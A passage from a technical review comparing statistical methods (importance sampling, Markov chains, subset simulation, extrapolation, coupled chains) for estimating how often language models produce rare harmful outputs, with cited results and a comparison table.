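Finding no harm is also weaker evidence here than in direct sampling. If no weight exceeds C, then h is at most C times the proposal's own harm rate, so n harmless draws give a 95% upper bound of about 3C/n. C is at least 1, and could be as large as 2²⁰, or about a million, if half of each next-token distribution comes from the original model and the handover is after 20 tokens.

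Without some knowledge of what the harmful texts are like, no proposal is guaranteed to find them faster than direct sampling does. Divide all texts into a million groups that each have probability one in a million under the deployed model. The proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to one, so at least one group has a probability of one in a million or less under the proposal. If the harmful texts are that group, the proposal takes at least as long to find them as direct sampling does. Importance sampling therefore can't reduce the three million harmless completions needed for an upper bound that assumes nothing about the harm.

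Importance sampling can be very efficient when the user knows how to direct sampling towards the event. Yang and colleagues train the proposal by adjusting the model's own weights, rewarding a signal related to the event and penalising departures from the original model. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly of the form "this token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens", with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. After training on 38,400 texts per event, 95% of estimates from 128 draws were within a factor of about 15 of the true value, averaged over 60 GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, direct sampling needed over 800 times as much computation. It needed at most 11 times as much for events that required three tokens in any order, and for common events the training took more computation than it saved.

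The reference values are computed by adding up the token's next-token probability at every position before its first appearance. The average of this sum equals the probability that the token appears, and every ordinary completion contributes to it. Direct sampling with token probabilities therefore already handles the events on which the method has the best evidence. Judged harm has no such formula, and the training signal would have to substitute for it. If the signal misses one kind of harm, the proposal may miss it too.

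Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' suffix-resampling chains on these token events, with 1.38 times the computing budget. The chains estimated moderately frequent events accurately but never produced an event with probability below about 10⁻⁵.

### Chains over inputs

To estimate how often a small model outputs a chosen token, Wu and Hilton run a Markov chain over inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. The chain's target distribution is proportional to p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where p is now the input distribution, M(x) is the model's score for the chosen token, and T is a temperature. At each step, the chain picks a position and uses the gradient of M to propose a replacement token likely to raise the score. The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the proposal.

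For each estimate, they run 32 parallel walks of 3,072 steps and discard the first 1,024 steps of each as burn-in, without testing for convergence. They estimate the normalising constant from the chain's samples, using the same identity that removes Z from the reweighting formula for h. They report that errors in this constant matter little compared with other errors.

Individual estimates have no error bars. Wu and Hilton measure accuracy by comparing the estimates for up to 256 tokens per setting with true values from 4.3 billion random inputs. The loss for a true probability p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The table gives averages over eight input distributions.

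| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Independent importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The chain did better on the two larger models, and independent draws did better on the smallest. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between input tokens, which the independent sampler ignores, matter more in larger models. An estimate has a loss of 1.48 when it is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton improved each method's accuracy by adjusting its outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator estimating the rate of a real rare harm has no such values to fit.

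Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, add a quick gradient-based test that discards poor proposals before the model evaluates them. This delayed-acceptance version cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, the estimates from both versions were far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chain rarely reaches the rare event within its budget, a failure that a fixed burn-in can't detect.

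Subset simulation estimates the probability of rare events in stages and needs only the model's text. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme responses, and use short Markov chains to refill the sample with prompts whose responses are at least that extreme. If three stages each keep 10% and 20% of the final sample meets the definition of the rare event, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. They estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations.

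Each chain starts from a prompt that has already passed the threshold, which reduces the need for burn-in. But only a few prompts pass, and all later samples descend from them, so a kind of failure missing from those few may never reappear. The estimate also depends on the prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generate from random vectors and another model's token embeddings. They describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of what happens in deployment.

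### Extrapolation

Extrapolation methods do without samples of the rarest events. They fit a trend where events are common enough to measure and extend it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries. They find that the highest probability of unwanted behaviour for any query in a set grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Angell and colleagues make a related forecast from their own estimates. If F is the share of queries with a harm rate below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries has a rate above it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one.

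They tested this forecast on their 7,725 reworded queries, using a random 30% to predict the rest. If rewordings of the same question appeared in both groups, the test was easier than forecasting for new questions. More generally, a sample of about 2,300 queries contains no direct information about a type of query that makes up one in a million. The forecast therefore relies on an assumption instead of a sampling guarantee. It assumes that the tail continues in the shape of the part already seen, which would be false if a rare jailbreak worked by a different mechanism.

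A user can also estimate the harm rate by extrapolating from a version of the model with its refusals removed. The user mixes the two models' next-token scores, with a share a from the original. Harm is common at small a, so the user can measure its rate there, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate as a function of a, and extend the line to a = 1, which is the original model. This method requires both models' token scores but doesn't require any harmful output from the original.

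The line may not be straight, and it may follow the wrong kind of harm. In the example of lists and stories, suppose the unrestricted version writes only harmful lists. As a rises, the measured rate reflects the lists and approaches 0.000001. The stories account for nine tenths of the original model's harm, but they noticeably affect the measured rate only near a = 1, where the user has stopped measuring. More samples at small a would make the fitted line more precise but would not correct it.

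Wu and Hilton extrapolate within a single model. They split its final internal activations into two parts, assume the parts are independent, and combine every observed first part with every observed second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. The method did better than the constant guess but worse on average than importance sampling at all three model sizes. Its accuracy levelled off as they added samples, which suggests that the independence assumption was at fault. They are still interested in such methods because sampling requires finding an example of the event. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives its probability immediately.

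### Coupled chains

Coupling addresses the burn-in of a chain directly. Run two copies of the chain, with X one step ahead of Y, so that each X_t has the same distribution as Y_t. Link their random choices so that they eventually meet, meaning that X_t = Y_(t−1), and stay together afterwards. Let τ be the meeting time. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017), use the estimator

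f(X_k) + Σ (f(X_t) − f(Y_(t−1))), summed over t from k + 1 to τ − 1.

Y_(t−1) has the same distribution as X_(t−1), so the expected terms cancel in sequence and leave the long-run average E_π[f]. The estimate from each pair is therefore unbiased even though the run is finite. The user can run independent pairs on many machines, average their estimates, and compute an ordinary standard error.

Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti, in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (2019), let X run L steps ahead and bound the total variation distance at step t by the average of

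max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes* (2019) traces the argument to Glynn and Rhee. The distance from π is at most the sum of the distances between the chain's distributions at steps t, t + L, t + 2L and so on, and each of those is at most the probability that the copies have not yet met. Unlike Chen and Botev's estimate, this bounds the distribution of the last state.

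Two text chains can meet at a full restart if they use the same proposal and the same random number. Each chain accepts a completion y with probability at least exp(β(φ(y) − 1)), so the chains meet in each step with probability at least ρZ exp(−β), where ρ is the chance of a restart. The average wait is finite and no longer than the burn-in certificate implies. The chains can also meet at a suffix move, but only if they already agree up to the cut, because the sampler can then give both the same new ending. Chains with different first tokens have to wait for a restart. A maximal coupling, the subject of *Maximal couplings of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2020), makes the chance of meeting in one step as large as possible, but for text it would require token probabilities.

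Short couplings can also mislead when harms are rare. In the yes-or-no example with full restarts, two copies of the chain that are both at harmless texts meet at the next step. If both start from ordinary completions with a lag of one, about one pair in 33,000 includes a harmful text, and that pair takes 50,000 steps on average to meet. The bound for step 1 is therefore 1.5, which is valid but useless, since the true distance is 0.5. A user who runs 1,000 pairs has a 97% chance of seeing none of the slow ones and would then estimate the bound as zero. Nearly all the unbiased estimates of the harmful share are also zero, but a few are in the tens of thousands, positive or negative.

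A longer lag fixes this. With a lag of 100,000, the leading copy is at a harmful text in 43% of pairs when the second copy starts, and the bound for step 1 is 0.5, which is exactly right. But each pair then requires at least 100,000 completions, which is the average number direct sampling takes to find one harmful text.

Coupling also does not give an unbiased estimate of the deployed rate. The formula for h divides one average under π by another, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Multiplying by an independent estimate of Z would avoid the division, but with a yes-or-no score, estimating Z from ordinary completions amounts to estimating h directly.

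### The methods compared

| Method | Burn-in | Error bound for a finite sample | Access needed | How small a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | None | Exact interval | Text | Upper bound of about 3/n |
| Tree search | None | Certain lower bound only | Token probabilities, activations | Any, but may be far too low |
| Rejection sampling | None | Exact interval for π | Text | No smaller than direct sampling |
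| Importance sampling | None | Loose, and only with a known limit on the weights | Token probabilities, usually the model's weights | 10⁻⁹ for chosen tokens |
| Wu and Hilton's chain | First third of the run | None | Gradients | 10⁻⁹ on very small models |
| Subset simulation | Short chains at each stage | None | Text | Depends on a graded score |
| Extrapolation | None | None | Varies | Any, if the trend holds |
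| Coupled chains | None for averages under π | None without a bound on meeting times | Text | No smaller than the underlying chain |
| Regenerative chain with restarts | Certified, but longer than the wait for an exact draw | Only with the restart constant, and wide | Text | Below direct sampling only with a graded score and suffix moves |
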